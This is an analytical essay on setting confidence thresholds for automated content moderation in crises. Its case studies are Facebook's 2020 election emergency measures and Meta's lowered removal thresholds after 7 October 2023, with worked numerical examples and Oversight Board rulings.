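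The flagging threshold should therefore depend on capacity as well as on the harm errors cause. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) study services such as hospital screening, where an algorithm flags people and encourages them to ask for help. In their example, 100 people have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each asks for help with probability 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 otherwise. A threshold chosen only by weighing the two kinds of error flags the top 40% and produces 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, ten go unused, so it should flag the top 60%. If it has only 10 places and fills them at random, less urgent cases crowd out more urgent ones, so it should flag only the top 30%.

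The choice of threshold matters more in some cases than in others. In the example with 40 places, flagging the top 60% instead of 40% raises the total score of the people served from 21 to 26. With 10 places, flagging the top 30% instead of 40% raises it only from about 7.0 to 7.1. Leaving reviewers idle is the worse mistake here, but the example leaves out any harm done while people wait. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds achieved up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold.

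### Saving reviewers for a few cases

Defenders of human review can accept all this and still argue that reviewers should check only a few well-chosen cases, as platforms do when they give certain accounts extra review. To test this with the example of 10,000 flags, suppose that the scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, that a false positive costs 1 and a false negative 4, and that nothing is lost while items wait. Without reviewers, the system acts on every flag scored above 0.2, and its errors cost 4,000 an hour. Suppose also that the reviewers can check 2,000 flags and are always right.

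| Which 2,000 flags the reviewers check | Loss avoided per hour | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The highest scores (0.8 to 1) | 200 | 5% |
| A random selection | 800 | 20% |
| Scores from 0.16 to 0.36 | 1,440 | 36% |

Checking a fifth of the flags can remove more than a third of the loss, so the reply is right that a few reviews can prevent much of it. But the choice of cases matters more than the number. Reviewing the highest scores first is the worst of the three policies because the system is usually right about those. It becomes the best policy if the system may not act without a person's approval, since it then takes no action on unchecked flags. If the flags double to 20,000, the 2,000 most useful checks are of flags with scores between 0.18 and 0.28.

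Whether a few careful checks beat many quick ones depends on how long reviewers need to understand each case. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before. If a three-minute check catches 95% of errors, a 36-second check catches 45% under their formula. Giving all 10,000 flags 36 seconds then avoids a loss of about 1,800, while careful checks of the best 2,000 avoid about 1,370. But if reviewers need 30 seconds to open and understand a case, only six seconds of each quick check remain, and the quick checks avoid about 380 while the careful ones avoid about 1,320. Reserving review for a few cases is therefore better for posts that need context, such as a slogan in another language, but not for images that a moderator can judge at a glance.

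The gains also shrink if reviewers defer to the system. If they find the truth in only half of the cases and otherwise accept the system's decision, the 1,440 falls to 720. Swaroop and colleagues found that people's over-reliance in the first half of a session predicted their over-reliance in the second. In an exploratory analysis, only people who did not over-rely were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without help. An operator could therefore use test cases with known answers to find the reviewers whose judgement adds something, and give them the hardest flags, though nobody has yet shown that this works for moderation in a crisis.

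The Patriot case suggests that giving people fewer decisions to review is not enough to prevent mistakes. The crews' eleven engagements in 30 days did not overload anyone, yet two were wrong. They lacked independent evidence and the time to use it. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, reserved every decision to fire for its own controllers, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to refer the decision upward, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the order did no harm. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017, almost fourteen years later.

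## Facebook's emergency measures in the 2020 US election

The restrictions on Patriot crews outlasted the danger by years. An operator can also end an emergency measure too soon, and critics accuse Facebook of doing this after the 2020 US presidential election. The company had prepared 63 temporary changes to its platform, which staff called "break the glass" measures, and it switched on most of the best-documented ones in the weeks around the vote on 3 November. It began withdrawing them at the end of November. On 6 January 2021 a mob broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's victory, and staff hurried to switch measures back on.

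The most detailed account is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a draft report by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack. The staff drew on internal documents and interviews with employees. The draft is openly critical of Facebook, but it contains dates and settings that the company has never published.

### What the measures changed

Most of the measures limited how far posts and groups could spread. Facebook demotes a post by ranking it lower in users' feeds, so that fewer people see it. In an internal email, a Facebook data scientist explained why demotion worked better than removal. The company removed posts automatically only at a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of flags were correct. At that setting, its classifier caught about 1% of hate speech. To catch even 10%, Facebook would have had to accept a precision below 25%, so more than three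 in four flagged posts would have been harmless. Under the cost-ratio rule, removing posts at that precision makes sense only if a false negative is more than three times as bad as a false positive. Demotion does less harm to a harmless post, so Facebook could use it on much weaker evidence.

One measure did away with the threshold altogether. If the classifier put the chance that a post was hate speech at 10%, Facebook demoted the post by 10%. Suppose that a demotion of d costs a post that share of its audience, and that the harm of each kind of error grows with its square. The expected loss is then

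p·C_fn·(1−d)² + (1−p)·C_fp·d²

which is smallest when

d = p·C_fn / (p·C_fn + (1−p)·C_fp)

If the two errors are equally bad, this gives d = p, which is Facebook's rule. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, a post with a score of 0.2 should lose half its audience. Proportional demotion at full strength was therefore a fairly mild policy for an emergency. In April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, limited its strength out of concern for user engagement, and he later allowed full strength only as an emergency measure.

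The committee's staff listed when Facebook switched a selection of the measures on and off.

| Measure | Switched on | Withdrawn | Restored | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote likely hate speech and incitement in proportion to the score | 20–29 October | 2–3 December | After the attack | Off 25 January |
| Freeze comments in groups with much hate speech and incitement | Late October | 1 December | After the attack | Off 29 January |
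| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October | 1–10 December | No | Off |
| Cap group invitations at 100 per user | Mid-October | 16 December | After the attack | Off |
| Demote users who repeatedly shared debunked claims | 5 November | 2–3 December | 14 January | Off 29 January |
| Favour news publishers with high quality scores | 7 November | 1–10 December | 13 January | Off 16 February |
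| Leave political groups out of recommendations | 20 October | No | Not needed | Permanent |

Facebook's limits on recommending groups were crude because its software struggled to classify groups less than two or three weeks old. The company stopped recommending any group under 21 days old, and then any political group. About 14.6% of recommendation views for political groups had gone to groups that it later took down, compared with 0.8% for other groups. So political groups were far more likely to be harmful, but about 85% of their recommendation views had gone to groups that Facebook never removed.

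### What triggered them

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president for integrity, gave the company's public explanation in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021). He wrote that the measures responded to specific signals, such as spikes in reported content, when a surge in activity might overwhelm the usual enforcement. For example, Facebook limited the reach of live videos that might relate to the election. It also automatically removed some posts at lower confidence than usual before anyone had reviewed them, as Meta (the company's name since 2021) would do again after 7 October 2023. Review capacity was already a concern because the pandemic had strained the moderation workforce.

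One internal Facebook metric scored the risk of violence based on hashtags and search terms. It rose nearly 45%, from about 400 on 31 October to a 24-hour average of nearly 580 by the morning of 5 November, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook’s Metric For “Violence And Incitement Trends” Is Rising*. The metric measured interest in risky topics, so it was only an indirect sign of how many people were calling for violence.

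Facebook switched on a second set of measures that week. One gave more weight to the company's secret quality scores for news publishers. Zuckerberg had delayed it in October because it would change which news sources people saw just before the vote. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that large mainstream publishers became much more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay.

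### From the vote to the Capitol

On 4 November, activists who falsely claimed that Donald Trump had won created a Facebook group under the slogan "Stop the Steal". It gained about 361,000 members in less than 23 hours before Facebook removed it because of calls for violence. The company had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen, so staff waited for the groups that replaced it to break other rules before acting. By the end of November there were 321 Stop the Steal groups, and Facebook had acted against 43.

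At the beginning of December, the incitement metrics had returned to pre-election levels, and Facebook set 8 December as the target date for withdrawing the measures. It eventually withdrew at least 34 of the 63. It extended several measures against incitement because staff were still worried about comments. Staff switched off three measures early by mistake, including the freeze on comments, and the company decided not to restore them.

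On 3 December, Facebook's leaders discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the emergency measures until the Georgia runoff election on 5 January. They concluded that the measures were for national events that might overwhelm normal processes, and that a state election did not qualify. On 7 December, the company's security team judged that the Stop the Steal protests were "losing momentum". The Electoral College confirmed Biden's victory a week later, and on 16 December Facebook lifted its cap on group invitations.

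Three days after that, Trump called supporters to a "big protest" in Washington on 6 January. The committee's staff found that the date had not been a major target for protesters until then. Twitter's safety staff noticed a change in tone immediately, and the chat service Discord closed a pro-Trump server within hours. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, recalled that he did not see really concerning signals until just after 1 January. On 5 January, he asked for a crisis team to be ready the next day.

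Staff began restoring measures while police were still securing the Capitol. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*, summarizing leaked company documents, said that by then it was too late. Facebook began removing posts with the phrase "Stop the Steal" only on 11 January, and it did not restore the extra weight for news quality until 13 January.

### Why Facebook withdrew them

Facebook's internal memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, from October 2021, defended the decision to withdraw the measures. It described them as blunt instruments, like closing all of a town's roads because of a possible threat in one neighbourhood. Limiting live video, for example, had also affected ordinary content unrelated to the election. According to the memo, the company withdrew measures only after careful analysis of data that showed a return to more normal conditions, and left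 some on until February. Rosen added that many stayed in place through Inauguration Day, 20 January, and that blaming the attack on the handling of one part of the election plan was "absurd". He had told reporters in November 2020 that the company had never planned to make the measures permanent.

Critics inside and outside the company pointed to other motives. Many measures slowed growth, and in February 2021 the Growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all those that affected groups. An assessment that month found that the lower cap on invitations had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and daily active groups by 1% to 2%, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes that staff cared about most. But it also noted that the cap had restricted 400 people inviting others to the first Stop the Steal group on 4 November and 250 the next day. An average over all groups would barely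 show the effect of a measure that mattered for only a few very fast-growing ones. Facebook also finished the assessment about two months after first lifting the cap, so that decision cannot have been based on it.

The committee's staff thought that fear of angering Republican politicians did more damage than the pursuit of engagement. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the team that designed the measures, proposed a working group to study false claims about the election. Chakrabarti said Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". On 2 December, while Facebook was withdrawing the measures, Rosen announced that Chakrabarti's team would be split up.

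These explanations are compatible. The incitement metrics fell, and the measures restricted a lot of harmless speech, so Facebook had a legitimate reason to want to end them. On this evidence, its mistake was treating the fall as a sign that the risk had passed, while declining to investigate the claims that were bringing people to the protests. ProPublica's *Facebook hosted surge of misinformation and insurrection threats* reports that at least 650,000 posts attacking the election appeared in public groups before 6 January, or about 10,000 a day. That is probably an undercount, because it leaves out comments, private groups and personal profiles.

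### What the measures achieved

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used data from Meta on views of links from more than a thousand news outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower while the measures were on, from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, than in the surrounding months. The researchers could not isolate the cause or tell which measures mattered, because the study had no comparison group and its period includes the five weeks in which Facebook had switched off the extra weight for news quality. They also note that a surge in election misinformation may have affected the estimate.

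They published the result as a challenge to an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023), who had randomly assigned some Facebook users to a feed in reverse chronological order from late September to late December 2020. Users who kept the normal ranking saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content than those with the chronological feed. But Facebook changed the normal ranking during the experiment, so the comparison partly measured the effect of the emergency settings.

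By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for about half of the published gap in untrustworthy content between the chronological and ranked feeds. If the chronological feed's level is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59, a gap of 41%. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, its level without them would have been about 78 (59/0.76), a gap of 22%. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their finding applies more to Facebook under emergency settings than to Facebook in an ordinary month.

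Several of the same researchers later studied the emergency period directly in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. The number of large cascades (posts with at least 100 reshares) that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90% between 1 July and 1 December, compared with about 30% for all large cascades. Much of the 90% fall came before October, so the emergency measures can't explain all of it.

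The size of the cascades is more informative, because the measures went on, off and on again.

| Period | Measures | Average reshares, false posts | Average reshares, political posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July – 8 October | Few | 770 | 735 |
| 9 October – 9 December | Many | 495 | 674 |
| 10 – 31 December | Few | 572 | 583 |
| From 1 January | Many | 534 | 645 |

False posts spread less whenever many measures were on. Political posts in general did not follow that pattern, which suggests that the measures affected misinformation specifically. However, the changes after December are small, and the dates are approximate. The last period also starts several days before Facebook restored anything in response to the attack. The academics asked Meta for details of the measures but did not get them. Meta paid for the project and its staff ran much of the analysis, although González-Bailón and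 colleagues write that outside academics had the final say over the paper. Their paper also cites an earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos, which found that the news-quality measure had minimal effects.

Removing posts achieved much less. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed about 2 million posts by 2,551 American news pages and influencers from 14 December to 15 January and found 10,811 that later disappeared. They could not see who deleted each post, but the patterns suggested that Facebook removed most of them. Posts typically gained 90% of their likes, shares and comments within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, the median removed post had been up for at least 21 hours, and removal prevented only 21% of the engagement it would otherwise have received.

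If harm is proportional to engagement, about 79% of it had happened before anyone acted. With the costs used in the first section, human review is worthwhile only for scores between about 0.12 and 0.22. Slowing the spread of posts would widen that range by giving reviewers more time. Among the posts removed in those weeks, 61 viral posts received 45% of all engagement and stayed up longer than the others.

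From 12 January, Facebook removed many older posts. Those it removed more than 30 hours after publication had already received almost all of their engagement, and Goldstein and colleagues estimate that removing them prevented only 0.6% of it. They therefore recommend studying ways to slow the spread of posts. Facebook had been slowing it with several of the measures it withdrew in December.

Nobody can say whether keeping the measures would have changed what happened on 6 January. Trump, cable television and other websites spread the same claims, and a smaller audience on Facebook might not have reduced the crowd in Washington. Facebook responded to a leaked internal report on its failure to stop the movement by saying that it knew it "didn’t catch everything" and that the report was not definitive, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*.

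### What an exit rule would have needed

Let q be the chance that the danger returns in the coming week, B the harm that a measure would then prevent, and C the cost of keeping it on for that week, including the harmless posts it suppresses. If the operator could not restore the measure in time, it should keep it on while q·B is greater than C. If it can restore it, only the share s of the harm that occurs before it is working again counts, so the condition becomes

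q·s·B > C

Suppose that B is 50 times C. If the operator can't switch the measure back on in time, it should keep it on while the weekly risk is above 2%. If restoring the measure takes an hour and only a tenth of the harm occurs in that time, the operator can switch it off once the risk is below 20%. An operator that can react quickly can therefore end emergency measures earlier. Facebook took a week to restore the extra weight for news quality, which is far too long if most posts reach their audience in a day or so.

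The risk q also depends on upcoming events. After 8 December 2020, the Electoral College still had to vote, Georgia had a runoff that would decide control of the Senate, Congress had to certify the result and Biden had to take office. Anyone could have listed these dates in advance, and Rosen wrote that Facebook had planned for a contested result and built its strategy to run through the inauguration. Election Day was the wrong reference point because the danger to the transfer of power grew after it. Calendar dates can still set a minimum, for example by keeping the measures in place until the last event that could trigger violence is over.

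The data Facebook relied on in December came from a platform with the measures switched on. If they were working, the data would show little harm while the measures stayed on, but not what would happen without them. A better test would leave a small random group of users without the measures and compare them with everyone else. That exposes some people to more harmful content, but it gives an early estimate of how much the measures suppress. The signals would also have to include false claims about the election result, which Facebook tracked for "situational awareness" but had no policy on.

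Withdrawing a measure in stages is another way to test it, if each stage is long enough for problems to show. Facebook cut the extra weight for news quality to 75% on 1 December, 50% on 3 December, 25% on 8 December and zero on 10 December. Its software needed two to three weeks to classify a new group, so it might not have identified a harmful group that started growing after the first cut by the time of the last, nine days later. With three weeks between steps, the last cut would have come on 2 February, almost two weeks after the inauguration.

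An exit rule also needs a condition for turning the measures back on and a named person authorized to do so without a new debate. Trump's 19 December call for the protest, 18 days before the attack, would have been an obvious trigger, but Facebook had already split up the team that knew the measures best.

The rule must also prevent the measures from lasting forever, because there is always another election and the risk never reaches zero. One solution is for each measure to expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it with evidence, and to become permanent only after an ordinary policy review. Facebook kept some measures for good. For example, it raised the confidence threshold for demoting likely hate speech from 50% to 70% on 9 December, returned it to 50% on 6 January and made the measure permanent later that month. The committee's staff thought that many of the 63 measures, if not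 most, could feasibly have stayed permanently, and Bagchi and colleagues think it might be valuable to keep the misinformation-limiting feed between elections.

### The 2024 and 2026 elections

Much less is known about emergency measures in later elections. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not have to register major changes to their algorithms, and that Meta has not updated their study's data set since 2022, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Meta changed its ranking in 2024 as it did in 2020.

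Meta's clearest measure in 2026 was to again block new political ads in the final week before the midterm elections (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*; Greenwood, 2026, *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here’s What to Know*). The window is tied to the date of the vote, which suits it to stopping false ads that opponents have no time to answer. It would not have covered the period that mattered most in 2020, when Facebook also paused all political ads between Election Day and the inauguration.

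Some of the 2020 tools would be hard to use again. Facebook relied on fact-checkers' ratings to demote people who repeatedly shared false claims, and Meta has since cut back its fact-checking. IANS's *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 19 members of Congress called the company's election safeguards inadequate because of that cutback and its growing reliance on AI.

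Other platforms would need different measures. *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms* (Corbeil and Ferentinos, 2026) describes a video from October 2024 that seemed to show a Kentucky voting machine switching a vote from Trump to Kamala Harris. Officials found no evidence of vote switching. A cap on group invitations would not have stopped the video, which reached 6.1 million views on TikTok, where recommendations carry posts far beyond an account's followers. On X, famous users gave it their own interpretation, and within a day it had also reached Meta's Threads.

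In the 2026 campaign, a Russian operation posted an AI-generated video attacking a Senate candidate in Texas. It attracted little attention on X until larger verified accounts shared it 12 hours later, after which it received more than 850,000 views. X removed the original only after the audience had seen it, and copies continued to circulate. X would have had those 12 hours to prepare if it had used a rule that slowed a post when a large account first shared it.

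## Meta's lower removal threshold after 7 October 2023

Facebook removed some election posts at lower confidence than usual in 2020, and its parent company, Meta, did the same with some posts after the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The attackers, led by Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza, killed an estimated 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages. Israel's military response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December.

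The war led to a surge of violent and hateful material on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. UPI (2023) reported that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in the first three days, a daily rate more than seven times that of the previous two months. After nine days the total had passed 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic, according to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024). If the two counts cover the same kinds of content, the daily rate had barely fallen.

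### Hiding comments and removing posts

Meta changed at least two sets of thresholds, and the better-known set applied to comments on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Meta normally hid a comment only if its classifier was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules on hateful speech. After the attack, managers cut that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. A letter from US senator Elizabeth Warren's office repeats these figures. Hiding is milder than deletion because a hidden comment moves to the bottom of the list, where readers can still open it with a click.

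Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts outright. The changes covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta described them to the Oversight Board, an outside body it created to hear appeals, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. The Board's decisions give no figures for these changes, and the 25% setting does not show how certain Meta's systems had to be before they deleted a post.

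Under the cost-ratio rule, hiding comments at 80% makes sense if wrongly hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a hateful one visible. Hiding them at 25% makes sense if leaving a hateful comment visible is three times as bad as wrongly hiding a harmless one. If nothing else had changed, the relative weight given to the two mistakes would have shifted twelvefold within two weeks, but the base rate had probably changed too.

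### How the cut multiplies mistakes

Suppose that 100,000 comments arrive in an ordinary week, that 4,000 are hateful and that the classifier's scores are calibrated.

| Score | Hateful comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 900 | 100 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,200 | 800 |
| 25% to 40% | 600 | 1,400 |
| Below 25% | 1,300 | 93,700 |

At a threshold of 80%, the filter hides 900 hateful comments and 100 harmless ones. At 40%, it hides 2,100 hateful comments and 900 harmless ones, and at 25% it hides 2,700 and 2,300. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% triples the number of hateful comments hidden, but it also hides 23 times as many harmless ones. This happens because harmless comments become much more common as scores fall, so each step down adds more of them than the last.

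If the war multiplies hateful comments by six while harmless ones stay the same, the filter still wrongly hides 2,300 comments at a 25% threshold, but it also hides 16,200 hateful ones, so mistakes are a much smaller share of what it hides. In a third case, the classifier also handles the local dialect badly and gives high scores to three times as many harmless comments.

| Threshold | Harmless share of hidden comments, ordinary week | With six times as many hateful comments | With six times as many and a weak classifier |
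|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 40% | 30% | 7% | 18% |
| 25% | 46% | 12% | 30% |

The same setting can thus be wrong about one hidden comment in eight or almost one in two, depending on the base rate. If harmless comments also rise sixfold, the base rate doesn't change. At the 25% threshold, 46% of the comments the filter hides are then harmless, and it hides 13,800 harmless comments a week, up from 100.

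The base-rate correction from the first section helps to judge Meta's thresholds. An old score of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. If the odds that a comment is hateful rise sixfold, a comment with that score has odds of 4 to 1, a real probability of 80%. Meta could then cut its threshold to 40% and be as certain as it was at 80%. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, summarising the Journal's report, gives a five- to tenfold rise in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. If nearly all the extra comments were hateful, the 40% threshold could have kept Meta's standard of certainty. That seems unlikely, because a war also makes people post ordinary grief, news and argument. Justifying 25% would require a twelvefold rise in the odds, which is above the reported range.

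### Classifiers of unequal quality

These calculations assume that a score means the same thing in every language. An audit that Meta commissioned after violence in May 2021 suggested otherwise. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* quotes the audit's finding that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The audit also criticised Meta for scanning Arabic posts for incitement but not Hebrew ones. Meta then built a Hebrew classifier, but acknowledged internally in October 2023 that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because there was too little data for it to work properly.

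A lower threshold has no effect where no classifier produces a score, so the cut to 40% probably did little about hateful Hebrew comments on Instagram. The cut to 25% applied to a dialect in which the scores were already unreliable. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew that was still on Meta's platforms. A measure that looked neutral between languages could therefore produce more false positives in the dialect and more false negatives in Hebrew.

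According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson defended the regional difference to the Journal. The spokesperson said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold there to match the results elsewhere. This argument is reasonable if the base rate really was higher, because a lower score would then correspond to the same certainty that a comment broke the rules. In that case, using identical thresholds everywhere would leave more hateful comments visible in the worst-affected place.

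But hateful comments would also have kept appearing if the classifier had been bad at spotting them in Palestinian Arabic. In that case lowering the threshold is a poor remedy, because the filter must hide many harmless comments to catch the hateful ones with low scores. Meta could have told the two explanations apart by having Palestinian Arabic speakers label a sample of comments with scores between 25% and 80%. If about 80% of the comments just above the new cut-off were hateful, the base rate explained the problem, and if most were harmless, the classifier was at fault. Meta has not mentioned such a check in its statements about the lower threshold.

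The comments that Instagram hid give some reason to suspect the classifier. One that The Intercept examined consisted of three Palestinian flag emojis, and others contained only flags and hearts, or hashtags such as one calling for a ceasefire. Meta's spokesperson confirmed that the company hid the flag in certain "offensive" contexts but said it had no special policy for the emoji. These few examples can't establish an error rate, but they do show a weakness in the base-rate correction, which assumes that harmless comments look the same as before. In October 2023 many more people had innocent reasons to post a Palestinian flag, and a classifier trained on earlier data could not have accounted for this.

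Meta also changed Facebook's default settings to limit who could comment on posts created in the region, a measure that did not depend on scores. This restricted many harmless comments too, but it did so equally in every language and gave nobody the message that a flag was offensive.

### The hospital video

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video that seemed to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and its caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army. Meta's automated systems removed the video for breaking the rule against graphic violence, which banned videos of bodies with visible internal organs outside medical settings. The user appealed, and an automated system rejected the appeal because the classifier indicated high confidence that the video broke the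 rules. No person reviewed either decision, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* ruling.

Meta's staff examined the video only after the Board chose the case. They could not tell whether it showed internal organs, but concluded that even if it did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had shared it to raise awareness of the violence. Meta restored it on that basis.

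An appeal is supposed to add evidence that the first decision lacked. Here the appeal used the same kind of score again, so, like the Patriot crew's IFF query, it added almost none.

The Board wrote that Meta's lower threshold may have made the error worse, but the stated reason for rejecting the appeal suggests a different cause. If the classifier was highly confident, the video might well have been removed under the old threshold too. The system scored how graphic the video was, when the outcome should have depended on why somebody had posted it. The Board noted that Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to add warning screens to graphic videos posted to condemn violence, and that it was unclear whether they could pass such cases to reviewers. Changing the threshold would not fix this, although a higher one would reduce the number of such videos removed automatically.

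### The hostage video

In the second case, the attackers filmed a woman begging for her life as they drove her away. About a week after the attack, a Facebook user posted the footage with a caption urging people to understand the horror of that day. Meta's systems removed it automatically because staff had placed a copy in a matching bank, a database of videos that the systems delete wherever they recognise them. The removal did not use a confidence score. Meta's rule at the time banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, whatever the poster's purpose.

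In *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the Oversight Board accepted that rule for the first days, when the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages and people feared that livestreamed executions would follow. Within the first week, though, families began sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and from about 16 October the Israeli government showed similar material to journalists. The video in this case was part of a campaign by the woman's family.

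The base rate had therefore changed even though the video was the same. At first, many copies might have been posted to celebrate the attack or humiliate the victims, but later more and more came from people trying to save the victims. A matching bank matches footage regardless of why it was posted, so it keeps deleting copies at the same rate however the mix changes.

Meta noticed the change and made an exception, but introduced it slowly.

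| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Banned all such footage and added copies to its matching banks |
| About 20 October | Allowed it with a warning screen, but only from accounts on a special list |
| 16 November | Allowed it from every account, for new posts only |
| 5 December | Announced the change publicly |

The special list belongs to a programme called cross-check, which guarantees extra human review to selected accounts. Meta started with these accounts because it was unsure that it had enough reviewers for everyone. This was sensible, and the Board accepted a staged introduction in principle. But for almost four weeks, accounts on the list could post footage that other users, such as a hostage's neighbour, could not. The Board concluded that Meta should have acted sooner, given how much the ban was restricting the families and their supporters.

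### Penalties withheld and a measure with no end date

A removal normally adds a "strike" to the user's account, and enough strikes lead to restrictions or suspension. Meta expected more mistaken removals, so it stopped adding strikes for some violations. Fox Business' *Meta unleashes plan to control 'potentially unwelcome or unwanted' comments* quotes Meta as saying that, with more content being reported, it knew harmless posts might be removed in error.

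The cost-ratio rule shows why this helps. Suppose that removing a harmless post does 1 unit of harm, an undeserved strike adds 2, and a missed violation does 4. With strikes, a false positive does 3 units of harm, so the threshold should be 3/(3+4), or 43%. Without strikes, it does 1 unit, and the threshold falls to 1/(1+4), or 20%. A platform that drops this lasting penalty can therefore act on much weaker evidence, but genuine offenders also escape their strikes.

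Meta told the Board that it waived strikes for posts removed by its matching banks. The Al-Shifa ruling does not mention a similar waiver for posts removed because of a classifier's score, and a lower threshold increases these removals. The Board thought that withholding strikes reduced the damage from emergency settings but was not enough, because users still could not share evidence of possible abuses.

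The Oversight Board accepted that the first response to a crisis can require exceptional temporary measures, and that a platform may sometimes temporarily put safety ahead of expression. But it did not accept that safety concerns justified erring towards removing graphic posts that raised awareness of possible war crimes. Such removals could even keep people in the war zone from getting information they needed to stay safe.

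The Board also pointed out that the situation had changed between October and November. In the first days, attackers were using social media to broadcast their own atrocities. By the time of the hospital video, journalists had little access to Gaza, internet connections kept failing, and footage from residents was one of the few sources of news. A false negative had probably become less harmful and a false positive more harmful, so the cost-ratio rule called for a higher threshold. Yet Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, 65 days after the attack.

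Meta called the changes temporary but, as in 2020, gave no rule for ending them. The Board could not tell whether the hostage exception came from Meta's crisis protocol or whether staff had improvised it, nor under what circumstances it would end. The Board did not require Meta to answer these questions in its rulings. It also made no formal recommendations, and Meta replied to the hostage decision that it would therefore provide no further updates on the case.

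Some of the damage may also be permanent. Meta told the Board that it keeps removed content for one year. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post within that time, but footage that might have been evidence in a war crimes case is lost if nobody identifies and preserves it by then. The Board urged Meta to keep such material for longer.

### What outsiders could measure

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) is the largest collection of individual complaints from the weeks after 7 October. The organisation asked people to send evidence of any online censorship related to Israel and Palestine, from any point of view. It examined 1,285 reports received by 28 November and judged that 1,050 showed Meta suppressing peaceful speech. All but one of those 1,050 involved support for Palestinians.

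Human Rights Watch cautions that this distribution may not reflect the overall pattern of censorship. People chose whether to respond, and the organisation published its appeal in English and Arabic on X, Instagram and TikTok, but in Hebrew only on X. There is also no denominator, so the cases cannot give an error rate.

They are also weak evidence about the threshold cuts. The posts came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, with a combined total of only 27 in Arabic and five European languages. The removal thresholds that Meta described to the Board applied only to content from Israel and Gaza, so other causes must explain many of the cases. Besides automation, Human Rights Watch blames Meta's broad ban on supporting organisations it considers dangerous, government requests, and inconsistent use of the exception for newsworthy content.

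The report describes over 300 cases in which users gave evidence that they could not appeal because the process did not work. The argument for acting first and reviewing afterwards depends on the review taking place, and these users did not get one. Meta told Human Rights Watch that during conflicts it might not be able to review everything, and that its temporary measures could inadvertently limit harmless or even helpful content.

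Meta's main defence is that violating content had surged, reviewers were scarce, and a lower threshold caught material that would otherwise have waited for human review. The theory supports lowering the threshold, since the threshold for acting without human review should fall as review gets slower. It does not show that 25% was the right figure, and checking this would require error rates by language.

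Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders asked Meta how many Arabic and Hebrew posts it had removed and how many removals it had reversed, but Meta has not supplied these figures. According to the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), Meta admitted lowering the confidence level for automatic action, but it did not split the 2.2 million items by language or acknowledge the stricter setting for the Palestinian territories. That total also combines deletions with warning labels, although deleting a harmless post does much more harm than labelling it.

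### The reversal of January 2025

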